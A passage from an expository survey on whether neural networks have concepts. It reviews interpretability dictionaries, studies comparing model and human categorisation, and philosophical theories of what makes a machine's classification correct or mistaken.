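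Jin and colleagues' method, C2R, adds a penalty, calculated over many inputs together, that rises when one feature is spread over two entries with similar directions. They compared C2R with nested dictionaries and with a simpler penalty on similar directions. Overlap here is the average cosine similarity between an entry and its nearest neighbour, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

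| Method | Absorption rate | Overlap between entries |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Nested dictionaries | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Penalty on similar directions | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C2R | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Nesting had the least absorption but reconstructed the activations slightly less faithfully than C2R. (The standard rate is lower than in Bussmann and colleagues' experiment probably because these dictionaries could use 100 entries at a time, which makes sparsity less pressing.)

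The repairs show that much of the absorption comes from the training objective and not from the network, but the repaired list may still not match the concepts the network uses. Shi and colleagues note that nesting imposes a hierarchy whether or not the network uses one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress real distinctions between features with similar directions.

These absorption rates also come only from first-letter tests. *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents another hierarchical design, uses first-letter tests too. There is less evidence about absorption in entries that track meaning. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found an entry for female words that had stopped responding to "Lily", while the nested version kept a general entry that still responded to it.

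### Hierarchies as shapes

Researchers can also start from categories that people have already listed and ask how a network should arrange them. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* for the last step of a language model. In that step, each word in the vocabulary has its own vector of weights, which turn the final activations into a score for that word.

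A vector for "animal" can be defined by the effect of adding it to the activations: it should make animal words more probable without changing the odds between mammals and birds, or between dogs and cats. The probability of every animal word must therefore rise by the same factor. This makes "cat" exactly as much an animal word as "dog", so the vector captures what psychologists call membership but not typicality.

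Suppose mammal words lie at (1, 1) in two dimensions, bird words at (1, −1) and all other words at (0, 0). The animal vector is (1, 0), and adding it raises the score of every mammal and bird word by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The step from birds to mammals is (0, 2). The dot product of the two vectors is 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0, so they are at right angles.

Park and colleagues prove that, if such vectors exist, the same holds further down the hierarchy. For example, the step from dogs to cats is at right angles to the step from birds to mammals. A set of alternatives forms the corners of a shape, which for mammals, birds, reptiles and fish would be a tetrahedron.

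To test the theory, the researchers took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and tested it on the others. For nouns in Gemma 2B, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0, as predicted. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors.

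*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles and shapes are trivial in spaces with so many dimensions. They also appear for opposites such as joy and sadness, and for random collections of words. In 2,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so they are nearly at right angles.

This seems a good objection to treating the angles and shapes as evidence of hierarchy. It is weaker against the test on held-out words, because a random collection gives no basis for predicting which other words belong to it. That test is good evidence that WordNet's categories can be read from the model's word vectors. But the researchers supplied the categories, so the test can't show that the network has only these.

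### Is there a list to find?

The disagreement between dictionaries could mean that a network has no privileged list of concepts, or that it has one and the tools miss it. Chanin and colleagues built a list into artificial data and showed that a tool can miss it even when its dictionary has exactly the right number of entries. But for a trained network, as Shi and colleagues stress, accurate reconstruction alone can't identify the right directions, because different dictionaries can account for the same activations.

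How the network uses its activations can sometimes settle which concepts to count. If later layers use the punctuation direction in the same way at every punctuation mark, a dictionary without it omits something the network relies on. If they use only the specific directions, "punctuation" is just a convenient summary for researchers. The experiment on "short" was a test of this kind, and it favoured the general feature. Steering experiments, which don't depend on a dictionary, also gave reasons to count seven weekday states in Llama.

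Such tests examine one feature at a time, and their results may not add up to a total. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten dictionary entries and one continuous curve describe the same character count, and calling that ten concepts or one would be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues observe that the geometric accounts they review treat concepts as static objects. They cite a study of number concepts that instead treats a concept as a set of relations that stay stable across contexts. If that study is right, a list of directions alone would not be a list of concepts. Most plausibly, there are facts about whether a network uses a particular feature, and dictionaries can get them wrong, but there is no single correct number of concepts in the whole network.

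The number also depends on what counts as one concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate an entry are a concept whether or not people have a word for them. An entry that responds to both tigers and cars is then mixed only relative to human vocabulary. People may also have no name for some of the concept vectors that researchers have extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. But under this definition the number of concepts can grow quickly, because Zhang and colleagues also count the inputs that activate several entries at once. Ten entries could yield up to 1,023 concepts.

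Human concepts are somewhat easier to count. A person who uses "comma" and "punctuation" in many different thoughts has both concepts and can apply both to the same mark. Evans's argument about recombination also gives a reason to count "blue" and "square" separately. Researchers could test a network for this separation by checking whether it handles blue the same way whatever the shape.

But nobody has a complete list of people's concepts either. It is unclear whether "make sure" expresses one concept or two, and people can think about things they have no word for. A person with both a prototype and a theory of tomatoes has one concept of tomatoes on Shea's account, while Machery would count two separate bodies of information.

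## Do machines' categories match human ones?

Researchers don't have complete lists of concepts to compare, so they compare people and networks one aspect at a time. They can check whether a network groups things as people do, treats the same members of a category as typical, and uses the category as people would. The results differ between these comparisons, and some depend heavily on how researchers extract a representation from the network.

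### Sorting the items from the classic experiments

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitized the ratings from 1970s experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The ratings cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture. The researchers then took the representations of the items' names from more than 40 open models, the largest with 72 billion weights, and used k-means to sort them into as many groups as there were human categories.

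They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which measures how much knowing an item's group in one sorting helps you predict its group in the other. Identical sortings score 1, and random ones score about 0. The models averaged about 0.45 for the vectors they look up for each word before doing any calculation, and about 0.55 at their best layer. Size made little difference. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, older programs that give each word a single fixed vector, did about as well as modern models. Those programs learn only from which words occur near each other, so that information seems to be enough to roughly reproduce the human groups.

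A score of 0.55 leaves plenty of disagreement, but not all of it is necessarily error. The psychologists had chosen the categories in advance, so a model that grouped knives, ovens and cups as kitchen things would score lower, even though a person might well group them that way too.

The match on typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how similar a model's representation of each bird, such as "robin", is to its representation of "bird", and compared the resulting order with people's ratings of how typical each bird is. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. Most models scored below 0.2, and BERT scored 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality than the initial word vectors.

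This is a questionable test of typicality because it measures how close each bird is to the word "bird", whereas Rosch and Mervis explained typicality by a bird's likeness to other birds. "Robin" may appear mostly in writing about gardens, and "bird" in more general writing, so the two words could be some distance apart even in a model that places robins at the centre of the birds. Measuring the distance from each bird to the average of the others would be fairer. The researchers also didn't ask the models which birds are typical, and a model might answer well even if these distances don't reflect typicality.

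### The cost of a grouping in bits

Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress their categories aggressively, while people keep detail that helps them reason flexibly. They base this on a measure that adds two costs:

total = bits + distortion

The first is the information needed to identify an item's group. Picking out one of eight items takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the items form two groups of four, finding an item within its group takes 2 bits, so identifying the group takes 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If they form four groups of two, finding an item within its group takes 1 bit, so identifying the group takes 3 − 1 = 2 bits. A single group of eight requires 0 bits, and eight groups of one require all 3.

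Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Suppose eight items lie along a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 13. Splitting them in the middle takes 1 bit and gives a distortion of 1.25, for a total of 2.25. Splitting them into four neighbouring pairs lowers the distortion to 0.25 but takes 2 bits, so the total is again 2.25. If someone swaps the items at 3 and 10 between the two groups of four, perhaps because of what the items are used for, the grouping still takes 1 bit, but the distortion rises to about 15.7.

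The groups that k-means found in the models had lower totals than the human categories at every number of groups tested. This was almost bound to happen, because Shani and colleagues measured distortion by distances in the models' representations, and k-means looks for groups that keep those distances small. Nearly any grouping made for another purpose would do worse, as the swapped items did. The result shows that human categories don't follow the models' distances exactly, which was already clear from the score of 0.55. It is weak evidence that people and models organize categories for different ends. The totals also had no clear relation to how well the models did on a broad test of knowledge.

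### Concepts derived from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a much closer match. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions instead of single words and asked it for the word each one described, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Each prompt began with some completed examples and ended with a new description and an arrow. The researchers took the model's activations at the arrow, just before it gave the word.

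The model gave exactly the right word for 80% of everyday objects after one example and for 89% after 24. It wasn't just copying from the prompt. When the prompt paired the target description with a wrong label, such as a random word, and contained no other examples, the model repeated that label. As the researchers added correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word instead.

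Xu and colleagues compared the activations with several kinds of human judgement. On a standard set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the activations' similarities correlated with the ratings at 0.776, against 0.464 for FastText, a program with one fixed vector per word. They also used the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three things and picks the one that fits least well. Psychologists like this task because it needs no category names or rating scales. Researchers can derive a network's choice from its similarity scores for each pair. If dog and cat score 0.7, dog and car 0.2, and cat and car 0.1, the car is the odd one out because dog and cat are the closest pair.

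Llama's choices agreed with people's 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree with one another, the researchers put the highest achievable score at 67.7%. Llama therefore got a little over halfway from guessing to that maximum. The people had judged photographs, while Llama had learned only from text, and it did worst where people's choices depended on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour.

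### Why the results differ

Both studies included Llama 3 70B, so the choice of model alone can't explain the difference. Some of it comes from how the researchers derived the representations. A description tells the model which thing the researchers mean, whereas the word "bat" alone could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. However, Shani and colleagues checked for ambiguous words and found that most of their items had only one or two meanings. The number of examples also matters, since the match with human similarity judgements improved as Xu and colleagues added more.

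The two studies also used different tests. Shani and colleagues had k-means find the groups unaided. Xu and colleagues averaged the known members of each of 23 categories and assigned each remaining object to the nearest average, as a prototype model would. They report 90.6% correct, but FastText scored 77.9% on the same test. The easier test and the different scale therefore probably explain most of the difference between 90.6% and 0.55, and the descriptions only part of it.

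Xu and colleagues didn't measure typicality. Their closest test compared a model's representations with human ratings of a category's members on some feature, such as the speed of different animals. They showed the model an example from each end of the scale, and its representations matched the ratings with a typical correlation of 0.82. This counts against the view that models keep categories but lose the differences within them. The representations contain this information, at least in a large model, but the researchers needed a suitable prompt to bring it out. Deriving representations from descriptions of Shani and colleagues' 1,049 items would show whether the same is true of typicality.

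Researchers can also question models directly instead of examining their activations. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave each of 77 open models 35,000 questions asking which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used the answers to build a map of 128 objects for each model and compared it with a map built from people's odd-one-out choices. The best predictor of a good match was whether a model had been trained to follow instructions. Larger models also tended to match people better, but size had no clear independent effect once the researchers controlled for other differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models that did worse on standard tests, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily judge similarity more like people do.

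### Lizards and fruit

People's categories also form a hierarchy. A dog and a fish look quite different, but both count as animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) that vision models often miss these broader relations. One image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

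The researchers gave 473 people three kinds of odd-one-out questions. Some compared pictures from broadly different categories, some required fine distinctions within one category, and some tested the boundary between categories. The researchers put the same questions to a range of vision models, before and after a repair. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

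| Question | Models before repair | Models after repair | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary between categories | up to 94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A classifier trained on labelled pictures has the lowest score in the first row, barely above guessing, yet another classifier of the same kind has the highest score on boundaries. This makes sense because training rewards a network for separating dogs from fish and from cars, but not for keeping dogs closer to fish than to cars. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, every category ends up equally far from every other.

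To repair the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large vision model until its similarities fitted a large collection of human odd-one-out choices. They used this "teacher" to sort a large set of photographs into broad clusters, and made new odd-one-out questions by taking two pictures from one cluster and a third from another. The teacher answered these, and the researchers then trained the other models to reproduce its similarities. After this training, the models placed the lizards closer to the other animals. The repaired models' scores on broad categories are higher than the agreement among people because the researchers compared the models with the majority answer, and individuals often depart from it.

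The repair shows that these networks can represent a human-like hierarchy but that ordinary training fails to produce it. It doesn't show that they would find one without people's judgements to copy. There is some evidence that the hierarchy is useful for more than imitating people. When the models had to learn new classes from one labelled picture each, the repair helped in 32 of 40 comparisons, although people had chosen those classes too. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle text as well as images, did about as well as the better unrepaired models, or slightly better.

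### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

A model could group things much as people do and still use the categories differently. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define each concept, then to say whether given examples fit it, produce examples of their own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

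The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the failure rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both producing and editing. The researchers doubled the classifying figure so that 1 would mean guessing, so the models actually misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The other two figures are plain error rates. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognized that its own line didn't rhyme.

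Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to question whether exams are good tests of machines. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus, so one question can expose the mistake. An exam works as well for a machine only if the machine can misunderstand things in the same ways people do. If a machine can define a haiku perfectly and still be unable to tell which poems are haikus, its definition is not evidence of understanding. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

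One could object that a definition isn't enough even for people, since a student can recite the quadratic formula and be unable to use it. The researchers therefore credited models with a concept only if they also classified several examples correctly. Models that met this added requirement were only slightly more likely to succeed later.

They have a weaker answer to the objection that people might fail these tasks too. They give examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, but report no results for people on the same questions. Many people who can define a sonnet can't write a good one. Some of the psychology questions asked whether posts from an online forum showed a particular bias, and informed people could disagree about that. Rhymes and syllables raise a different problem. A language model reads tokens that don't show how a word sounds, so it may fail to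 rhyme because it has poor access to sounds, not because it has a poor grasp of what rhyme is.

A further test avoids some of these problems by checking whether models agree with themselves. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an instance of that concept. On a scale where 1 again means guessing, inconsistency averaged 0.22, ranging from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.03 for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. This suggests some of the inconsistency was a weakness of particular models. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 0.04 here and still misclassified nearly a quarter of the examples in the main test.

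All these models are well behind the current leaders, so the error rates are out of date. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates, only on some machines making mistakes unlike people's, which still seems true of current models. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, likewise suggests that the models' successes and failures form a pattern found in no natural intelligence.

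### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

More recently, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The study also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and counted a family as passed only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated tries and variants. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

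Much of this drop follows from the scoring. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will answer four questions in a row correctly only 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. The lower figure therefore reflects what a small error rate means for someone who needs the right answer every time, not a separate weakness. The researchers also kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so error rates on a random set of easy questions would probably be lower.

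Few of the questions are directly about categories, but counting the mugs without steam requires a model to apply "mug" and "steam" to a picture. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. A model that has the concept of a mug may therefore still miscount the mugs because it fails to detect one.

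McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people are also inconsistent, but mostly about borderline items. A model that is inconsistent about those items may be behaving as people do, so inconsistency about clear cases is better evidence that its categories differ from human ones.

### Airplanes with broken engines

Using a category well also means knowing when its usual features don't apply. People expect airplanes, including red ones, to be fast, but not airplanes with broken engines. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested this in two families of open models with 199 category-feature pairs. They compared how likely a model was to continue "Airplanes are" with "fast" and how likely it was to use the same word after phrases such as "Red airplanes are" or "Airplanes with strong engines are".

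Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant context such as "red", and the pass rate rose from 71% of pairs in the smallest model to 96% in two of the larger ones. But they were worse at using context that supported the feature, such as strong engines. The smallest model treated the feature as more likely in such contexts for 82% of pairs, while the largest did so for only about half, no better than chance. Models of every size also did poorly when the context weakened or contradicted the feature. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize the bare statement "airplanes are fast" more firmly.

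The result for airplanes with strong engines may have a simpler explanation. After such a specific phrase, a good language model may give more probability to a comparison or a technical remark, and so less to "fast", even if it represents these airplanes as fast. The researchers checked their measure against text that the models wrote freely, and the two agreed well overall, but the measure could still be wrong for one type of phrase.

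To find out how training text affects this, they trained a small model from scratch on children's stories that included two invented categories: "valins", which are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. Some versions of the model were trained only on repeated statements of the rule, and others on a mixture that included individual members, exceptions and explanations of the exceptions. The versions trained on the mixture used the categories more flexibly. The experiment didn't include people, so it can't show whether a person given the same stories would do any better.

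### People and networks learning the same categories

Experiments with new categories are especially useful when people and machines learn the same ones, because neither can rely on what they already know about birds or furniture. Psychologists have a standard set of six such tasks, which Roger Shepard and colleagues introduced in 1961. In one version, learners sort eight shapes into two categories. Each shape is large or small, black or white, and triangular or square. In the easiest task, one category contains all the black shapes. In the second, it contains the black triangles and the white squares, so a learner has to combine two features. The next three tasks have a rule with exceptions. In the sixth, changing any single feature moves a shape into the other category, so people more or less have to memorize all eight.

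Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making*, looked for a network for which these tasks have the same order of difficulty as they do for people. They had Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, write about 10,000 everyday classification problems, such as telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their salt, fat and protein. They then trained a separate, much smaller network on these problems to predict the label of each new example from a series of earlier examples and their correct labels. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so it learned each new category only from the examples in its input.

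On Shepard's tasks, people's average error rose from 2% for the first to 20% for the sixth, and the network found the tasks hard in the same order. A similar network that had practised on artificial problems fitted the human results much less well. The type of practice therefore seems to matter. In the everyday problems, as in real data sets, a few features usually did most of the work and a simple weighted sum could often separate the categories. That favours the first task and is little help with the sixth. (The researchers tuned how randomly each network answered to fit the human error rates, but this alone wouldn't put the tasks in the right order.)

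The network resembled people in other ways too. When people repeatedly classified the same 14 items, a prototype model described their early choices better and an exemplar model described their later choices better, perhaps because people had memorized the items by then. Neither model described the network's early choices better, but its later choices also shifted towards the exemplar model. In another experiment, the network classified six of seven new items as most people did and was undecided about the seventh.

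This is good evidence that practice on everyday problems can produce human-like learning, but not that people learn in the same way as the network. Among several models compared on individual choices in Shepard's tasks, the network best described an estimated 43% of people, and an older statistical model with no such practice best described 41%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Claude 2 supplied problems that made another network learn more like a person, but language models did worse when the researchers used them directly to predict people's choices.

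## What makes a machine's classification correct or mistaken?

Researchers count a network's errors by comparing its answers with human labels. This shows how useful the network is to them, but a network isn't mistaken just because its category differs from the human one. To have a category, a system must be able to misapply it, even if it lacks the idea of error that Davidson required. If everything a network put in a category belonged there, the network could never be wrong, and calling it right would be uninformative. Something other than the network's own responses must therefore determine what belongs in the category.

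### Cows and horses at dusk

Suppose engineers train an image classifier on photographs of farm animals. It outputs "cow" for cows but also for brown horses at dusk. We could say it represents cows and makes mistakes about some horses. We could also say it represents the category "cow or brown horse at dusk" and never makes a mistake. Both descriptions fit all of the classifier's outputs, past and future. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because of the "or", and associate it mainly with Jerry Fodor. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies it to machine learning, where a theory of representation has to explain how a state can have a definite content when other things sometimes cause it by mistake.

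A classifier's accuracy depends on what its outputs represent. Imagine a test with 1,000 photographs: 100 of cows, 20 of brown horses at dusk and 880 of other things. The classifier outputs "cow" for the first 120 and for nothing else. It is 98% accurate if that output represents cows, and 100% accurate if it represents cows or brown horses at dusk.

One tempting answer is that the classifier represents whatever its output carries the most information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures information as the drop in uncertainty about one thing that comes from learning another:

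I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. In the test, there are about 0.53 bits of uncertainty about whether the output is "cow". Learning whether the photograph shows a cow removes about 0.39 bits, while learning whether it shows a cow or a dusky brown horse removes all 0.53. So on this theory, the category is "cow or dusky brown horse". The same would happen with any other error, because the set of things a system responds to always matches its responses best. Yetman treats carrying information as only one condition for representation and leaves open what determines the content.

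In 1977 the philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions. Dusk might then be abnormal, which would make the classifier's response to horses at dusk an error. But dusk is normal for a camera that films a field all evening. We need to know what the classifier is for before we can say which conditions are normal for it.

### Functions that come from training

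Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan looked to a system's history to explain what makes its classifications correct or mistaken. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. On their approach, called teleosemantics, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of nerve cells in the first visual area of the brain. Evolution favoured these cells because their activity correlated with edges in the scene, so a cell that fires when there is no edge is in error.

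Networks have no evolutionary past, but training resembles selection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, including this one. They suggest that the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing the training error. If the cow classifier's training set included brown horses at dusk with the label "horse", then training selected against the response "cow" to them, and any such response that survived is a malfunction.

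The case is harder if the training set contained no dusky horses. A network that responded only to cows and one that also responded to dusky horses would then have had the same training error. Fodor complained that selection can't determine which description is correct when several fit the same past cases. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that an explanation should mention only what made a difference. Cows were in the photographs when the response reduced the error, and dusky horses never were, so mentioning them would add nothing to the explanation.

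This reply seems good, but it only deals with things that were absent from training. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stood on grass. Responding to cows and responding to cow-shaped things on grass would explain the network's success equally well, so its training history would not settle whether the category includes a real cow on a beach or a plastic cow on a lawn.

Another objection concerns systems with no history. In 1987, Davidson imagined Swampman, a being who came into existence by chance and was physically identical to an ordinary person. According to classical teleosemantics, Swampman's states would represent nothing. By the same reasoning, a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of the trained cow classifier could never misclassify a horse as a cow. (Downloaded copies of trained weights are different, because they exist as a result of the original's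 training.) Such a coincidence is too improbable to matter in practice, but the view still implies that nobody could tell from the weights alone whether a network represents cows.

Yetman criticises a related view that ties representation to successful behaviour. Someone who lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. The example is a good reason not to require success on every occasion, but a weaker objection to requiring past success, since people keep making maps because maps have helped them.

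### Labels and intentions

Suppose the people who labelled the training photographs mistook some dusky horses for cows. Training would then favour weights that make the classifier output "cow" for those horses. If the category depends only on what training selected for, the classifier is right to call them cows. It is more natural to say that the classifier learned a mistake, because the labellers meant to apply "cow" only to cows.

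Cappelen and Dever hold in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that facts outside a network fix what its outputs mean, and that training on labelled examples can anchor an output to a property. They adapt Saul Kripke's account of names, in which someone first attaches a name to a thing, and later speakers who inherit the name refer to that thing even if most of what they believe about it is false. Kripke treated words for kinds in a similar way. If people introduce the word "gold" with a pile of samples and a few turn out to be pyrite, the word still refers to gold. Likewise, a classifier's output can still mean "cow" even if a few horses in the training data were mislabelled as cows.

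It is hard to say how many is a few. If half the samples had been horses, the output might have meant "large brown farm animal", or nothing definite. Changes after training make this harder, and Cappelen and Dever discuss a cancer detector that drifts. Suppose a hospital keeps retraining such a detector, and it gradually starts responding to harmless moles as well. At first, each response to a harmless mole is an error. If the doctors then start to rely on the detector as a general test for changes in the skin, these responses will eventually stop being errors, but neither the original labels nor the original intentions determine when.

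Engineers' intentions also aren't enough on their own. Engineers could attach the name "cow" to one output of a network with random weights. By their standard, it would misclassify many pictures, but nobody would say that it had the category of cows. Intentions provide a standard of correctness, but to have the category, the network must also have come to respond to cows through some contact with them, if only through photographs. Intentions provide no standard for groups that nobody had in mind, such as those a clustering algorithm finds.

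### Reading the rule off the weights

Perhaps researchers could avoid all this history by opening up the network and finding the rule it follows. Kripke gave a famous argument, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, that suggests they could not. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

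x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57
x quus y = 5 otherwise

In that case you should have said 5. All your past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

If your disposition to say 125 fixes the rule you were following, then the answers people give when they forget to carry a digit are correct too, because people are also disposed to do that now and then. In the same way, the dusky horses become members of the classifier's category. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models and adds that the sceptic can ask how anyone knows that a disposition is a plus disposition and not a quus one.

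Researchers know more about a network's dispositions than about a person's. They have all the weights, so they can calculate what it would output for any input it can take, including sums nobody has given it. They can also find out how it reaches its answers. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes a network that tells cats from dogs and fits the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well. Researchers can't tell from its answers to ordinary photographs which feature it uses, but they could find out by changing the ears alone and tracing the effect through the layers. In the same way, they could establish that a network doesn't compute quus.

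This answers only half of the sceptic's question. Suppose the weights show that a network adds correctly up to 20 digits and outputs nonsense after that. One person says that it adds but fails at long sums, while another says that it perfectly computes a function that matches addition only up to 20 digits. They agree about every weight and output but disagree about what the network ought to output. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), which also starts from Wittgenstein, similarly argues that studying a network's parameters won't reveal its rule for applying a word, because that rule exists only in use.

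Barman and colleagues report that models added almost perfectly when the numbers were no longer than those in training, but that accuracy collapsed beyond that length. They argue that a system that had acquired the rule would get worse gradually, as it ran short of memory or precision. The collapse is good evidence that the models' method doesn't extend to longer numbers, but weaker evidence that they don't add, since a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display also fails abruptly. Calling the collapse a failure also assumes that addition is the standard for judging the models' answers.

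Barman and colleagues recommend testing whether models can form general rules. They ask a model to write down the function behind one problem and apply it to the numbers in another, using 214 such pairs of school mathematics problems. This is a better way than setting more sums to tell whether a model grasps the method or was lucky with particular numbers. However, a sceptic can still ask what the model means by the plus sign in its formula.

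Kripke himself concluded that no inner fact settles the matter, and that an answer counts as correct because it survives a community's practice of checking and correcting. Barman and colleagues think this favours people over models, since other speakers continually hold a person to the rule, whereas a model in a test is only compared with a fixed record of past judgements. The difference is smaller for models in use, because users correct them and developers can train later versions on the corrections. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) reverses Kripke's order of explanation, holding that the norms for using a word depend on what the word means. If that is right, people's corrections are evidence of what the rule is but don't create it.

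### Borrowing words from other people

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave the community a different role, that of helping to determine what a person's concepts refer to. In Burge's example, a patient suspects that the arthritis in their joints has spread to their thigh. Doctors use "arthritis" only for a disease of the joints, so the patient is wrong, but only if their concept refers to arthritis and not to some broader condition that can also occur in thighs. Burge held that it does, because the patient uses the public word and would accept a doctor's correction. This view, called social externalism, solves a human version of the disjunction problem.

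It does less for the cow classifier, which prints a word but doesn't take part in conversations or accept corrections. A chatbot does both. In 2021 Patrick Butlin used social externalism to argue that some machines could share our concepts and others could not. The argument has five main premises:

1. To have the concept of a rash, a system must be able to represent rashes, and not only the word "rash".
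2. What a system represents depends on what it is for, because its internal states have the function of carrying the information it needs for its task.
3. The task of a pure text predictor is to continue a text in a likely way, which requires information only about language.
4. The task of a medical chatbot is to work out what is wrong with the user and recommend what to do, which requires information about skin and rashes.
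5. A system that uses our words, and adjusts its use of them to ours, can share the concepts that those words express without ever perceiving the things themselves.

Butlin concluded from the first three premises that GPT-3, a 2020 language model that only predicted text, could not refer to skin or rashes. The other two premises allow a medical chatbot to refer to them, provided it can also recombine its representations, as the generality constraint requires.

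The fifth premise draws on three existing explanations of how people share concepts, which Butlin extended to chatbots. The most familiar is deference, as when a chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a tattoo, then changes how it uses the word when the user corrects it. The second is borrowing a reference, where a system treats its own symbol as standing for whatever the public word stands for. A person can do this after only hearing that there is an architectural genre called "prairie style". The third is using other people as detectors. If a system activates a symbol whenever users say they have a headache, the symbol will roughly track headaches.

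Someone can share a concept without the experience that most people associate with it. Butlin pointed to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy but understood English, including its words for what she couldn't see or hear. Her case only partly answers the objection that a chatbot can't know what a headache is if it can't have one, because Keller could still feel pain and warmth.

Butlin also considered the objection that GPT-3 must represent the world because it answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly. Butlin replied that the model could answer that Richard I was king of England before John even if it represented only how common certain sentences are. In Butlin's view, what a device's states represent depends only on its proper function, meaning the performance that guided how people made or modified it. Using a text predictor to answer medical questions therefore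 doesn't change what its states represent if that use had no influence on its form.

The third premise is the most doubtful. A task about words can still require information about what the words describe. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. Such models can develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces and affect the models' predictions. Training presumably favoured these states because tracking the board helps predict moves.

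A board game is an easy case because it has strict rules and one exact position at any time. Ordinary writing about skin has neither, and Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the point to ordinary text only tentatively. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports Millikan's condition that a state must perform its function through some mapping onto affairs in the world, and finds such a function hard to identify in training on text alone. Butlin's conclusion about pure predictors may therefore be correct for models trained on text about rashes, even if it is wrong for models trained on games.

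### Assistants trained on tasks

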